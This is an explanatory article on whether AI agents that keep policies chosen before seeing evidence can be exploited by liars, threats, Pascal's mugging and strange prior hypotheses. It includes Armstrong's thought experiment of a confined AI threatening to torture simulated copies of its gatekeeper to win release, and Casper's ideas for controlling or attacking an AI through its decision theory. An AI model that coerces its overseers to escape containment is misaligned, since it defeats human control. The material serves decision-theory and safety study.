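# Exploitability of AI agents that honor policies chosen before seeing the evidence

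## What it means to honor a policy chosen in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under most of the standard rules, the agent revises its beliefs in light of everything it has observed and then takes the act with the best expected result. Such an agent is *updateful*. Under a smaller family of theories, several of them written with artificial intelligence in mind, the agent carries out the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. A *policy* is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An agent that keeps to such a rule is *policy-honoring*, or in technical terms *updateless*.

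The obvious worry about an agent that honors policies chosen in advance is that others will exploit it. If it hands over money because of events that never happened, others may be able to profit at its expense by inventing such events, threatening it, or committing to a course of action first. This worry is more pressing for software than for people. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect forecasters of their behavior, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights.

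### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict the agent's choices, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is the kind that pays on tails.

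Omega is a *predictor*, a party that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Heads and tails are two *branches*, ways events could have gone as judged from before the evidence arrived, and by the time Omega speaks the heads branch is *unrealized*. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to all branches before it sees any evidence, here one half each. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

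0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, because Omega then neither collects on tails nor pays on heads. Judged from after the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The agent's goals have not changed in between, and neither has anything Omega did.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The deal happens once and the agent never meets Omega again, so it can't gain a reputation by paying. The coin may be deterministic, so the agent can't assume that another version of it collects the prize in a parallel world. The agent also couldn't have made a *commitment*, a binding choice of future behavior that others can learn of, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. With advance notice, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega the $100. According to the entry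 on the problem at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this theory took shape, people generally agree that an agent able to commit beforehand should do so, but disagree about whether an agent that never had the chance should pay.

### The two decision rules

Write *b* for a branch, P(*b*) for its prior probability, π for a policy, and U(*b*, π) for the utility the agent gets in branch *b* if π is its policy. The policy-honoring agent follows this rule:

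choose the policy π that maximizes Σ P(*b*) × U(*b*, π), summed over all branches *b*.

It then looks up what π prescribes for the thing it has observed and does that. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out as an algorithm in just these two steps, the first of which makes no use of the agent's observations at all. The updateful agent, having observed *o*, follows another rule:

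choose the act *a* that maximizes Σ P(*b* | *o*) × U(*b*, *a*), summed over all branches *b*,

where P(*b* | *o*) is the probability of the branch given the observation. Once Omega has reported tails, the probability of heads is zero, the $10,000 drops out of the second sum, and only the −$100 is left. In the first sum the heads term keeps its weight of one half, and its size depends on what the policy prescribes for tails.

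The two rules usually agree. If what the agent gets in each branch depends only on what it does in that branch, the first sum splits into separate pieces, one for each possible observation, and each piece is the updateful agent's sum multiplied by a constant. Maximizing each piece separately maximizes the total, so the two agents behave identically. They differ only when something in one branch responds to what the agent would do in another, such as a predictor or a rival who has read the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. When it isn't, the agent that selects policies does better because it can choose any policy, including "condition on everything", while the updateful agent can only condition.

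The word "updateless" can therefore mislead, because such an agent does respond to evidence. Wei Dai (2009) illustrates this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn. The best policy across all possible orders of draws is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at the start and four ninths after a single red. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities.

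The conflict between the rules can also arise without a being like Omega, from an ordinary wish to keep a secret. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice reasons, then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. When she draws a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar on each high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents for the sake of the hand she might have drawn, and the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

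Several theories describe agents of this sort, and their differences occasionally matter. Updateless decision theory began with Dai's post. Its agent is a program that chooses each output by its consequences in every possible world it cares about, including worlds its observations have ruled out. In the version McAllister sets out, the agent chooses the whole mapping from observations to acts at once. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Its agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure, taking into account that anything that runs or accurately models the same procedure will produce the same output. MacDermott and colleagues analyze this theory as a combination of updatelessness and a "logical" notion of causation, under which the agent's choice also settles the choice of a twin running the same code. Updatelessness alone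 is enough to make an agent pay Omega.

Resolute choice is an older idea, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. A resolute agent updates its beliefs but carries out the plan it adopted earlier. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes resoluteness, which concerns an agent's relation to an earlier plan, from updatelessness, which concerns the point of view from which the agent sets up the choice. The two differ in counterfactual mugging, where the agent had no earlier plan to carry out and has to ask what it *would* have planned. McClennen's chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) addresses the objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, and instead choose afresh when the moment comes. The objection looks weaker for software, since a programmer can write a system that looks up its policy and executes it.

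### Why anyone would want such an agent

The most appealing case for policy-honoring agents is a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a ride to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give the driver the money. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An updateful agent that has reached the city has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps the money. It knows this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without it.

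If the 99% holds for honest and dishonest promises alike, the agent that would refuse to pay in the city has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. That is about $979,000 less, and the agent needs no contract or other enforcement mechanism to achieve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is the same as one in which an agent sees two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A predictor filled the second box only because it forecast that the agent, on seeing both full, would leave the $1,000 behind. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $11,000 for agents that take both boxes and $990,010 for agents that leave the $1,000 when they see the million. Many people who would pay the driver would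 take both boxes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, defends taking both as rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative, but grants that those who irrationally take one box mostly end up rich.

Part of this disagreement is about what a decision theory is for. *Coherent Care* distinguishes advising someone who already stands in front of the boxes from designing a procedure that will face the boxes and every other situation. An adviser can treat the contents as settled, but a designer has to account for how often the procedure will find the second box full. Exploitability is a question for designers, because an adversary who can predict the agent responds to its whole procedure and can choose which situations to put it in.

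Agreeing that the hitchhiker should pay does not quite commit anyone to paying Omega, though. LessWrong's entry distinguishes the two cases by who benefits. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because it is the kind of agent that pays, so it benefits from its own policy, whereas in counterfactual mugging the benefit goes to a possible self in a branch that did not happen. The entry also describes a symmetric variant in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the opposite result. In that variant, the policy-honoring agent ends up $9,900 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the updateful agent gets nothing.

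### Three measures of exploitation

*Exploitation* is an adversary's gain at the agent's expense that another available policy would have prevented. The size of that expense depends on the standpoint used to measure it, and much of the disagreement about whether policy-honoring agents are easy to exploit comes from people using different standpoints.

One measure of exploitation is the agent's loss in the branch that happened. It holds fixed everything already settled and compares the agent's act with the best act available at that point. By this measure, paying Omega loses $100. But paying the driver loses $1,000, and paying in the symmetric variant loses $100, even though agents that pay there finish richer than agents that refuse, however the coin lands. The measure is poor evidence of exploitation because it counts the hitchhiker as exploited by the driver who rescued it. It still has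 some value, because the agent's owner lives in the branch that happened and has lost the $100.

A second measure is the expected value an agent loses, judged by its own prior. This is the expected value of the best available policy before any evidence arrives, minus that of the policy the agent follows. A policy-honoring agent that calculates correctly scores zero by definition, while an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging loses $4,950. The measure's weakness is that an agent with an absurd prior can also score zero. *Coherent Care* concedes that updateless decision theory needs a prior from outside, a disadvantage not shared by theories that consider only the present situation.

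The third measure is the loss once adversaries adapt to the policy. Let A(π) stand for what adversaries do after learning that the agent's policy is π, including which situations they stage and what they claim or threaten. Let V(π, A(π)) be the agent's average result in the world as it actually is. The loss is then

the maximum over policies π′ of V(π′, A(π′)), minus V(π, A(π)).

Adversaries respond afresh to each alternative policy. Calculating the losses the agent could have avoided while holding their behavior fixed would be a mistake, because under another policy they might never have approached it. If the prior contains a correct forecast of how others will respond, the second and third measures agree. Adversaries profit when the two measures differ.

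Suppose it becomes known that a certain agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Omega is honest and the coin is fair, so Omega loses $4,950 on average in each round against this agent. Nobody who wanted the agent's money would offer it this game. To profit, an adversary would have to skip the toss or fail to pay on heads, but that is a different situation, for which the policy can prescribe a different act. A commenter on Nesov's post made the same point, that the agent commits to paying in exactly the case described, not to paying "anyone who asks". Whether a real agent could tell the honest game from a fake one depends on its evidence. In the problem as stated, paying is a loss by the first measure but not by the other two.

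The hitchhiker does worse. If the driver learns that the agent will honor any price below the value of its life, she can ask for $999,999. The agent is still better off than it would have been in the desert, so accepting is not a mistake by its own prior if it thinks it can't influence the price. But a known policy of paying at most $1,000 would have saved it almost all of that money, provided the driver would rather have $1,000 than drive on alone. By the third measure, the driver has exploited the agent, even though everything she said was true.

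### Threats, offers and two games

A *threat* is an announcement that, unless the agent complies, the speaker will do something that leaves both of them worse off than if the speaker had never turned up. An *offer* is an announcement that the speaker will benefit the agent if it complies, and will otherwise leave it where it would have been without the speaker. Omega's proposal is an offer, and so is the driver's, even if she phrases it as "pay or I leave you here", because the agent was dying before she arrived and she loses nothing by driving on. Soares and Fallenstein describe a threat in which a researcher demands $100 million to deactivate a computer virus that would otherwise cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Blackmail depends heavily on predicting the victim because carrying out a threat harms the speaker, who would rather not have made a threat that fails.

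Two games from game theory isolate the bargaining problems. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each driver's best result is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result for both is a crash. A driver who is sure the other will go straight does best to swerve, so the advantage goes to whoever first convinces the other that they will not turn.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and considers only the current proposal accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this keeps nearly everything.

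## False claims about events that did not happen

The simplest way to exploit a policy-honoring agent is to lie to it about a coin toss. A stranger tells the same story as Omega and asks for $100, but there was no coin and no $10,000. Nesov ruled this out in *Counterfactual Mugging* by stipulating that Omega is known to be honest. Without that assumption, the agent has only the stranger's word for the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a response on LessWrong, traces the 0.5 in the agent's calculation to Omega's statement that it had tossed a fair coin.

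An updateful agent is safe from this attack, because it turns away honest and lying claimants alike.

### The 1% threshold

A policy specifies what the agent does given what it observes, and here the agent observes only that someone makes the claim. Unless something else distinguishes honest claimants from liars, the agent gives both the same answer. Whether it should pay depends on how common honest claimants are.

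Let r be the share of requests that come from honest claimants. Under a policy of paying, every request costs the agent $100. An honest claimant asks for money on tails and hands over $10,000 on heads, and the two results are equally likely, so for each honest request there is on average one honest payout. Per request, the policy of paying is worth

r × $10,000 − $100

which is positive only if r is greater than 1%. Suppose that 1,000 requests come in and ten of them are honest. The agent pays out $100,000. About ten other honest tosses came up heads and brought in $100,000, so the agent breaks even. Since an honest claimant asks for money only half the time and a liar always asks, the break-even point is 49.5 liars for each honest coin toss.

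The agent can therefore profit even when nearly all of its payments go to liars. If 2% of requests are honest, it gains an average of $100 per request. But if it believes that half of all requests are honest when only one in a thousand is, it loses an average of $90 per request while expecting to profit.

A realistic r for strangers is probably far below 1%. The honest game loses money for whoever offers it, so anyone who offers it to make money is lying. Honest claimants would have to be eccentric benefactors or experimenters who can also forecast the agent's behavior. An agent whose prior reflects this refuses ordinary con artists, just as an updateful agent does.

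The policy can also depend on the agent's history with claimants. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing tails ten times in a row, so a stranger who reports such a run is probably lying. A policy that stops paying a stranger after ten straight tails limits the loss to $1,000. Liars can get around this by using a new name each time, so the agent should also track payouts across all claimants. If it has met a thousand requests and never received $10,000, it has good reason to think that honest claimants are rare.

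### When liars adapt

So far r has been a fixed number, but more people will lie when lying pays more. The calculation below, which does not come from the literature, assumes that each lie costs the liar *c* dollars in time, effort or risk, and that potential liars are plentiful, know the agent's policy and want only money. It also assumes that the agent cannot tell honest requests from false ones, and that honest claimants turn up at the same rate whatever its policy is.

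If the agent pays everyone, each lie earns 100 − *c* dollars. As long as *c* is below $100, more liars arrive, and they don't compete with each other because the agent pays each one in full. When there are 49.5 liars for each honest toss, they collect $4,950 per honest toss, which is everything the agent gains from it. If more arrive, the agent does better by refusing everyone.

The agent can do better than always paying or never paying if it pays each request with probability *q*. A liar then expects to make 100*q* − *c* dollars, which is negative if *q* is below *c*/100. By setting *q* just under that level, the agent makes lying unprofitable, and only honest claimants still have a reason to approach it.

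What the agent earns from them depends on how they treat an agent that pays only sometimes. Suppose that the reward scales with the predicted probability of payment, so that an honest claimant hands over $10,000 × *q* on heads. Per honest toss, the policy is then worth

0.5 × $10,000*q* − 0.5 × $100*q* = $4,950*q*

so the agent keeps up to *c*/100 of the $4,950 that it could have had in a world without liars.

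| Cost of a lie | Upper limit on the probability of paying | Agent's gain per honest toss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $49.50 |
| $10 | 10% | $495 |
| $50 | 50% | $2,475 |
| $100 | 100% | $4,950 |

Every dollar added to the cost of lying, up to $100, is worth another $49.50 to the agent per honest toss. This is the main reason to require verification, which makes false claims expensive.

The result depends on the assumption about rewards. If honest claimants reward only agents that are certain to pay, an agent that pays 1% of the time receives nothing on heads and still pays $100 on 1% of tails. It loses an average of 50 cents per toss, so it should refuse everyone unless lying costs more than $100. The random draw must also be secret, because liars who could predict it would approach the agent only when it was going to pay.

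Paying everyone can still be the better policy when there are few potential liars. If there are at most *N* of them for each honest toss, paying everyone is worth at least $4,950 − $100*N*. At a lying cost of $1, that beats the $49.50 from random payment as long as *N* is below about 49. An agent might sensibly pay everyone if it deals only with a small, known group, but it should not if it takes requests from the open internet.

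The updateful agent earns nothing in any of these cases. A policy-honoring agent that correctly forecasts how liars will respond does at least as well, because refusing everyone is one of the policies it can choose. Liars profit from an agent that did not foresee them when it chose its policy.

### Pascal's mugging

The liar in these examples promises $10,000 but could just as easily promise more. Paying is worthwhile if r is greater than the sum requested divided by the sum promised. If the liar raises the promise to $10 billion and the agent's estimate of r stays the same, the agent will pay as long as it thinks that more than one claimant in 100 million is honest.

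Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes an extreme case. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows give 3↑↑3, which is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and four give a far larger number.

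Under Solomonoff induction, a standard formal version of Occam's razor, the longer the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, the less probable the hypothesis. A program for 3↑↑↑↑3 is very short, so the size of the threat makes the stranger's story only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with a string of zeros as long as the Bible after the decimal point. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability leaves a number that is still, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

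A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less, since without evidence the two possibilities ought to cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Even a tiny difference in probability is enough to decide the calculation when it is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. Yudkowsky expected most people to dismiss the stranger, but he worried about an AI that would carry out the calculation literally.

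Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses, reasoning that the larger the promised repayment, the less likely he is to see it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he will keep *any* promise he might make that night. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name his promise, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one such day to Pascal. The expected gain, in happy days, is

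1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Neither story involves a predictor or an unrealized branch, and Bostrom's Pascal is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, so the attack works on updateful agents. Choosing a whole policy instead of a single act does not obviously help. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that once this became known, anyone could manipulate such an agent by naming a big enough number. That is a good reason to want a different agent, but it doesn't change the agent's calculation, because paying five dollars to every mugger who will ever live is still negligible compared with losing 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

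Policy-honoring agents are also vulnerable to a combination of the two attacks, in which the stranger says that the coin came up tails and that heads would have brought the agent 1,000 quadrillion happy days. An updateful agent ignores this claim. A policy-honoring agent with Pascal's probabilities and values pays, and it never gets a chance to catch the lie, because the stranger owes nothing after tails. Pascal can at least check the next day whether the magic has happened.

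### Replies to Pascal's mugging and what they cost

One reply is to cap utility. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent that cannot value anything at more than 20 billion units. A mugger who asks it for 20 units must then convince it that his chance of delivering is better than one in a billion, however much he promises. One objection in the essay is that an immortal agent might one day reach its cap, find every further act equally worthless, and starve. Another is the difficulty of setting the cap for an agent whose mission is to relieve the suffering of a growing population.

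The starvation objection applies only to a hard cutoff. Utility can rise forever while approaching a limit, so that the agent always prefers more to less. The drawback is that an agent close to its limit barely cares about large further gains or losses. If a billion lives have already brought it most of the way to that limit, it will make little effort for the next billion.

Another reply is to start with a prior that penalizes large stakes. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that situations in which a great many people get hurt should correlate little with what a random person claims to be able to do. If 20 quadrillion lives depend on one person's choice, very few people can be in that position, so the chance of being that person might be about one in 20 quadrillion, which is small enough to cancel the stakes.

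But this rule also discounts large stakes that are real. The essay notes that under it, we should start by thinking it almost impossible for humanity to do anything about global warming, because the result would affect so many future people. Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Pascal's Muggle* that a severe enough penalty makes evidence useless. In his example, a shabby stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. An observer who gave the offer a prior probability below one in 10^(10^100) of being genuine should apparently keep believing it is bogus, because even evidence that multiplies the odds by a trillion trillion removes only 24 of the 10^100 zeros.

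Yudkowsky had earlier considered penalizing hypotheses for the computation they require, which would make a simulation of 3↑↑↑↑3 people very improbable. But the same rule would make it more likely that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop than that they are real.

A penalty on large promises must lower their probability at least as fast as the promises grow, or the mugger can always succeed by promising more. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that a penalty can also be too steep. A mugger who wants $20 could ask 2,000 times for a penny instead, each time with a proportionately smaller promise. If probability falls faster than the promise grows, the agent might accept all the small deals and refuse the single large one, although the totals are the same. If probability falls exactly in proportion, so that doubling the promise halves its probability, the agent treats both alike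 and the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

An agent could also ignore very small probabilities altogether. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests a principled reason to do this, which is that such probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that the cutoff remains somewhat arbitrary. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* shows how to take money from an agent with a cutoff. Suppose the agent treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero and is offered a game in which it rolls a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and losing a dollar on a 20. The agent ignores the possible loss, so it plays and loses about four cents per roll on average. The same trick works against a smaller cutoff if the die has more sides.

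For an agent that has to deal with liars, the proportional penalty looks like the best of these options if it applies to claims by people who want something from the agent, because they choose their numbers to persuade. There is much less reason to apply it to facts such as the number of people global warming will affect, which nobody chose. This distinction doesn't settle every case, since a swindler can also cite real facts. But it blocks the combined attack described above, because if r falls in proportion to the promised reward, the size of that reward no longer affects whether the agent pays.

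### Threats against simulated copies

In a thought experiment Stuart Armstrong published in 2010, the false claim concerns the listener's identity. An AI confined to a computer asks a man called Dave to let it out. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture only those that decide not to let it out. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

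An updateful listener who believes the AI and cares mainly about his own future will agree to release it. Several million copies and one original are all having this experience, so he is almost certainly a copy. As a copy, he would be tortured for refusing and would lose nothing by agreeing. If he is in fact the original, his agreement frees the AI.

A policy-honoring listener should compute something else. The original and the copies run the same decision procedure, so a single policy settles what all of them do. Let *D* be the harm done by releasing the AI, *N* the number of copies and *T* the harm of torturing one of them. Let *a* be the probability that an AI makes this threat to a listener who would give in. Let *b* be the probability that an AI makes it to a listener who would refuse, and then carries it out. Giving in has an expected cost of *a* × *D*, and refusing has an expected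 cost of *b* × *N* × *T*. The listener should refuse if

*b* × *N* × *T* < *a* × *D*.

Suppose there are three million copies and releasing the AI would be as bad as torturing 100,000 of them. The listener should refuse if *b* is less than a thirtieth of *a*. If releasing the AI would be worse than torturing all three million, he should refuse even if *b* equals *a*.

*b* is probably small. An AI that can copy the listener perfectly can run one copy, watch it refuse, and learn that the threat will fail. Torturing millions more copies would only waste computing power it could use for its next plan. So the better the AI is at simulating the listener, the less it gains by threatening one who would refuse. The exception is an AI that has bound itself to carry out its threats no matter what, which raises the problems of blackmail and of committing first.

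Bluffing strengthens the case for refusal. Any AI can claim to be running copies, whether or not it has the computing power or knows enough about the listener. Armstrong's AI has talked to Dave through a text terminal for 23 seconds, which is hardly enough to reconstruct his mind. A listener with a policy of giving in releases every AI that makes this claim, while refusing a bluffer does no harm, so bluffers increase *a* without changing *b*.

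The AI might instead threaten to torture simulated strangers, which requires no knowledge of Dave's brain. Dave then has no reason to doubt that he is the original, but if he cares about the strangers, the same inequality applies with *N* as the number of strangers. In both versions, a policy-honoring listener has an advantage over an updateful one because he considers how his policy affects whether anyone makes the threat. He loses this advantage if his prior greatly overstates *b*.

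Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes controlling an AI by encouraging it to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will shut it down if they disapprove of its conduct. Developers might tell it, for example, that they simulated its precursors before running them in the real world. The method works best on a system that can nearly satisfy its goals. A system that values every additional paperclip equally might misbehave even when it thinks it is probably in a simulation, because it could make so many more paperclips if it turned out to be in the real world. Casper also warns that the belief could fade as time passes and no simulators intervene.

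### Weaknesses of updateful agents

Casper's proposal is part of an early general account of how to attack an AI through its decision theory. His "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions. The flaw, which could come from the system's design or training, would rarely matter in normal use but would lead the system to make obviously bad choices when an adversary sets up the right situation.

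His list of nine weaknesses includes updatefulness but not updatelessness, partly because he asks whether an agent that maximizes utility would want to commit to a decision theory in advance. In his version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $1 on tails and pays $10 on heads, so an agent that refuses gives up an average of $4.50 per toss. But his Omega is honest. If claimants may be lying, paying at these stakes is worthwhile only if more than 10% of requests are honest. If 5% are, an agent that pays loses an average of 50 cents per request, so refusing is no longer a weakness.

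Some of the other traps on the list involve no lies. In one, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. It has put $3 in the box it expects the agent to leave and a $1 charge in the box it expects the agent to take. An agent that considers only what its choice causes treats the contents as fixed. If it thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, it expects to win $1 on average, so it plays and loses $1 every round. Its mistake is to treat the forecast as unrelated to its choice, and an updateful agent could avoid that mistake.

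Another trap, the St. Petersburg game, catches both kinds of agent if their utility rises in proportion to money without limit. The prize starts at $2 and doubles each time a fair coin comes up heads, and the game ends at the first tails. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, and the agent will pay any finite price to play. Here too the agent believes a claim it ought to doubt, because no real opponent can cover unlimited winnings. If the prize is capped at 2^30 dollars (about $1 billion), the expected prize is $31.

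Casper also considers which kind of agent is likely to result from training. Common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, judge each choice by the rewards that come after it, and he argues that this leads to updateful behavior. A method that credited each choice with the rewards of the whole episode, including those already received, would instead favor policy-honoring behavior. If he is right, the fake coin toss would work on few systems trained in the usual way, although Pascal's mugging might still work on them. That could change if such systems gain control of their own design. Casper points out that an agent can use its decision theory to decide whether to keep that theory. An updateful agent that expected to meet honest Omegas would have reason to rewrite itself as one that pays, and it would then also need a policy for dealing with liars.

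## Strange hypotheses in the agent's starting beliefs

A policy-honoring agent can go wrong without hearing from a liar or anyone else, because possibilities it has since ruled out still count in its choice of policy. A strange possibility with enough weight can change what the agent does.

### Nomega

One extension of counterfactual mugging adds a second being, Nomega, who predicts whether the agent would pay Omega and gives $10,000 to an agent that would refuse. Nomega asks for nothing and offers no choice. Suppose the agent's prior gives a weight of 0.25 to Omega with heads, 0.25 to Omega with tails, and 0.5 to a world that contains Nomega instead. A policy of paying Omega is then worth

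0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475

and a policy of refusing is worth

0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

so the agent refuses. When Omega turns up and reports tails, the agent learns that it doesn't live in Nomega's world, but it still refuses.

Meeting Omega is excellent evidence against Nomega, but the report of tails is equally good evidence against heads. An agent that disregards Nomega for this reason should also disregard the $10,000 it would have won on heads, and then it has no reason to pay Omega.

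In general, if *w* is the total weight on Omega and *n* the weight on Nomega, the agent pays only if $4,950 × *w* is greater than $10,000 × *n*, so Omega has to be slightly more than twice as probable as Nomega.

If Nomega doesn't exist, the agent's refusal costs it an average of $4,950 for each coin that an honest Omega tosses. Nobody has tricked the agent out of this money, so the loss is a mistake, not exploitation. It becomes exploitation if someone who profits from the agent's choices influenced its prior.

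### Replies to Nomega

One reply is that opposite beings cancel out. For every Nomega, there could be a being that pays $10,000 to agents that would pay Omega. If the two have equal weight, they add the same amount to both policies, so the choice between the policies depends only on Omega's offer.

But the cancellation has to be nearly exact. If Omega's weight is one in a million, the agent will refuse as soon as the Nomegas outweigh their opposites by about half that much. Abram Demski points out that the less probable a situation is, the more likely something else in the prior outweighs it, and counterfactual muggings are very improbable.

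Another reply is that Nomega is a more complex hypothesis than Omega. Nomega responds to what the agent would do on meeting Omega, so a description of Nomega has to include a description of Omega. Under a prior based on program length, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. Two extra bits for Nomega are enough to make the agent pay, and 100 would cut Nomega's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

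This works against a Nomega who pays $10,000. But as with Pascal's mugging, it doesn't work against one who pays 10^40 times as much, unless the agent also has a cap on utility or a penalty on large rewards. It is also weak against beings whose description doesn't mention Omega.

The third reply is that the appeal to Nomega proves too much. If anyone may add beings to a problem, they can add one that pays $50,000 to agents that would pay Omega, or one that rewards betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma, and so get any answer they like from any problem. Thought experiments are useful only if they exclude such additions, just as they exclude freak accidents.

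That is a good rule for comparing decision theories, and Demski accepts it as the most useful practice. But it doesn't protect an agent acting in the real world. The author of a thought experiment can stipulate that the prior contains only Omega and a coin, whereas a real agent has to start with a prior broad enough to learn what kind of world it is in.

### Lizard worlds

Demski's own 2024 example does not involve Omega. An agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will find itself in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake, and they richly reward an agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. They overlook that an updateful agent would not have changed its behavior on Earth to please them. If the reward is $10,000, the arithmetic is the same as for Nomega, and the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth. A large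 enough reward would also stop it from paying the driver who rescued it from the desert.

When an updateful agent with the same prior sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely on Earth as in Lizard World, its probability for Lizard World drops from 50% to about 0.1%. The policy-honoring agent can be just as sure that it is on Earth, but it still gives Lizard World a weight of one half when choosing its policy.

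Wei Dai doubts that this problem is special to policy-honoring agents. An agent that updates on evidence might start out nearly certain that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life, and nothing it saw would change its mind. In both cases, Dai answers that a reasonable prior gives such beings little weight. He thinks that deciding what a prior should contain is a problem for philosophy and doesn't have much to do with learning.

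Demski replies that designers of updateful agents have more ways to deal with the god. Hypotheses about heaven and hell usually affect what the agent should expect to see, so evidence can count against them. People training the agent can also correct its estimates of how good each choice is. Neither remedy changes the weight the lizards had before any evidence arrived. A preference for simple hypotheses also helps less against the lizards, because a hypothesis in which they reward good conduct on many planets doesn't need to describe Earth in particular. Demski grants that bounded utility would weaken this last point, since the lizards would have to spread a limited reward over many planets. He also concedes that he overstated his case when he suggested that any broad prior would leave the agent obeying imaginary lizards.

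Dai is right that a good enough prior solves the problem, but a policy-honoring agent needs a much better prior than an updateful one. If the designers of an updateful agent get the initial weights badly wrong, evidence can correct most of the error. The designers of a policy-honoring agent can't rely on that correction wherever what happens in one branch depends on what the agent does in another, so they have to get those weights right at the start.

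### Nosy neighbors

A related problem arises when the agent is unsure what it ought to want. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski imagines a superintelligent machine whose designers have narrowed human values to two equally likely possibilities, puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will learn which is true within three seconds of being switched on.

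If each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where it is true, there is no conflict. The best policy is to find out what humans value and make that, which is worth 95 on average. But some values extend to other worlds. Someone who cares about patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, as a piece of abstract mathematics cares about them whether or not anyone ever runs it. Demski calls hypotheses of this sort "nosy neighbors". If both hypotheses are equally nosy, the value of puppies or rainbows in the unrealized world counts in full:

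| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that world value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

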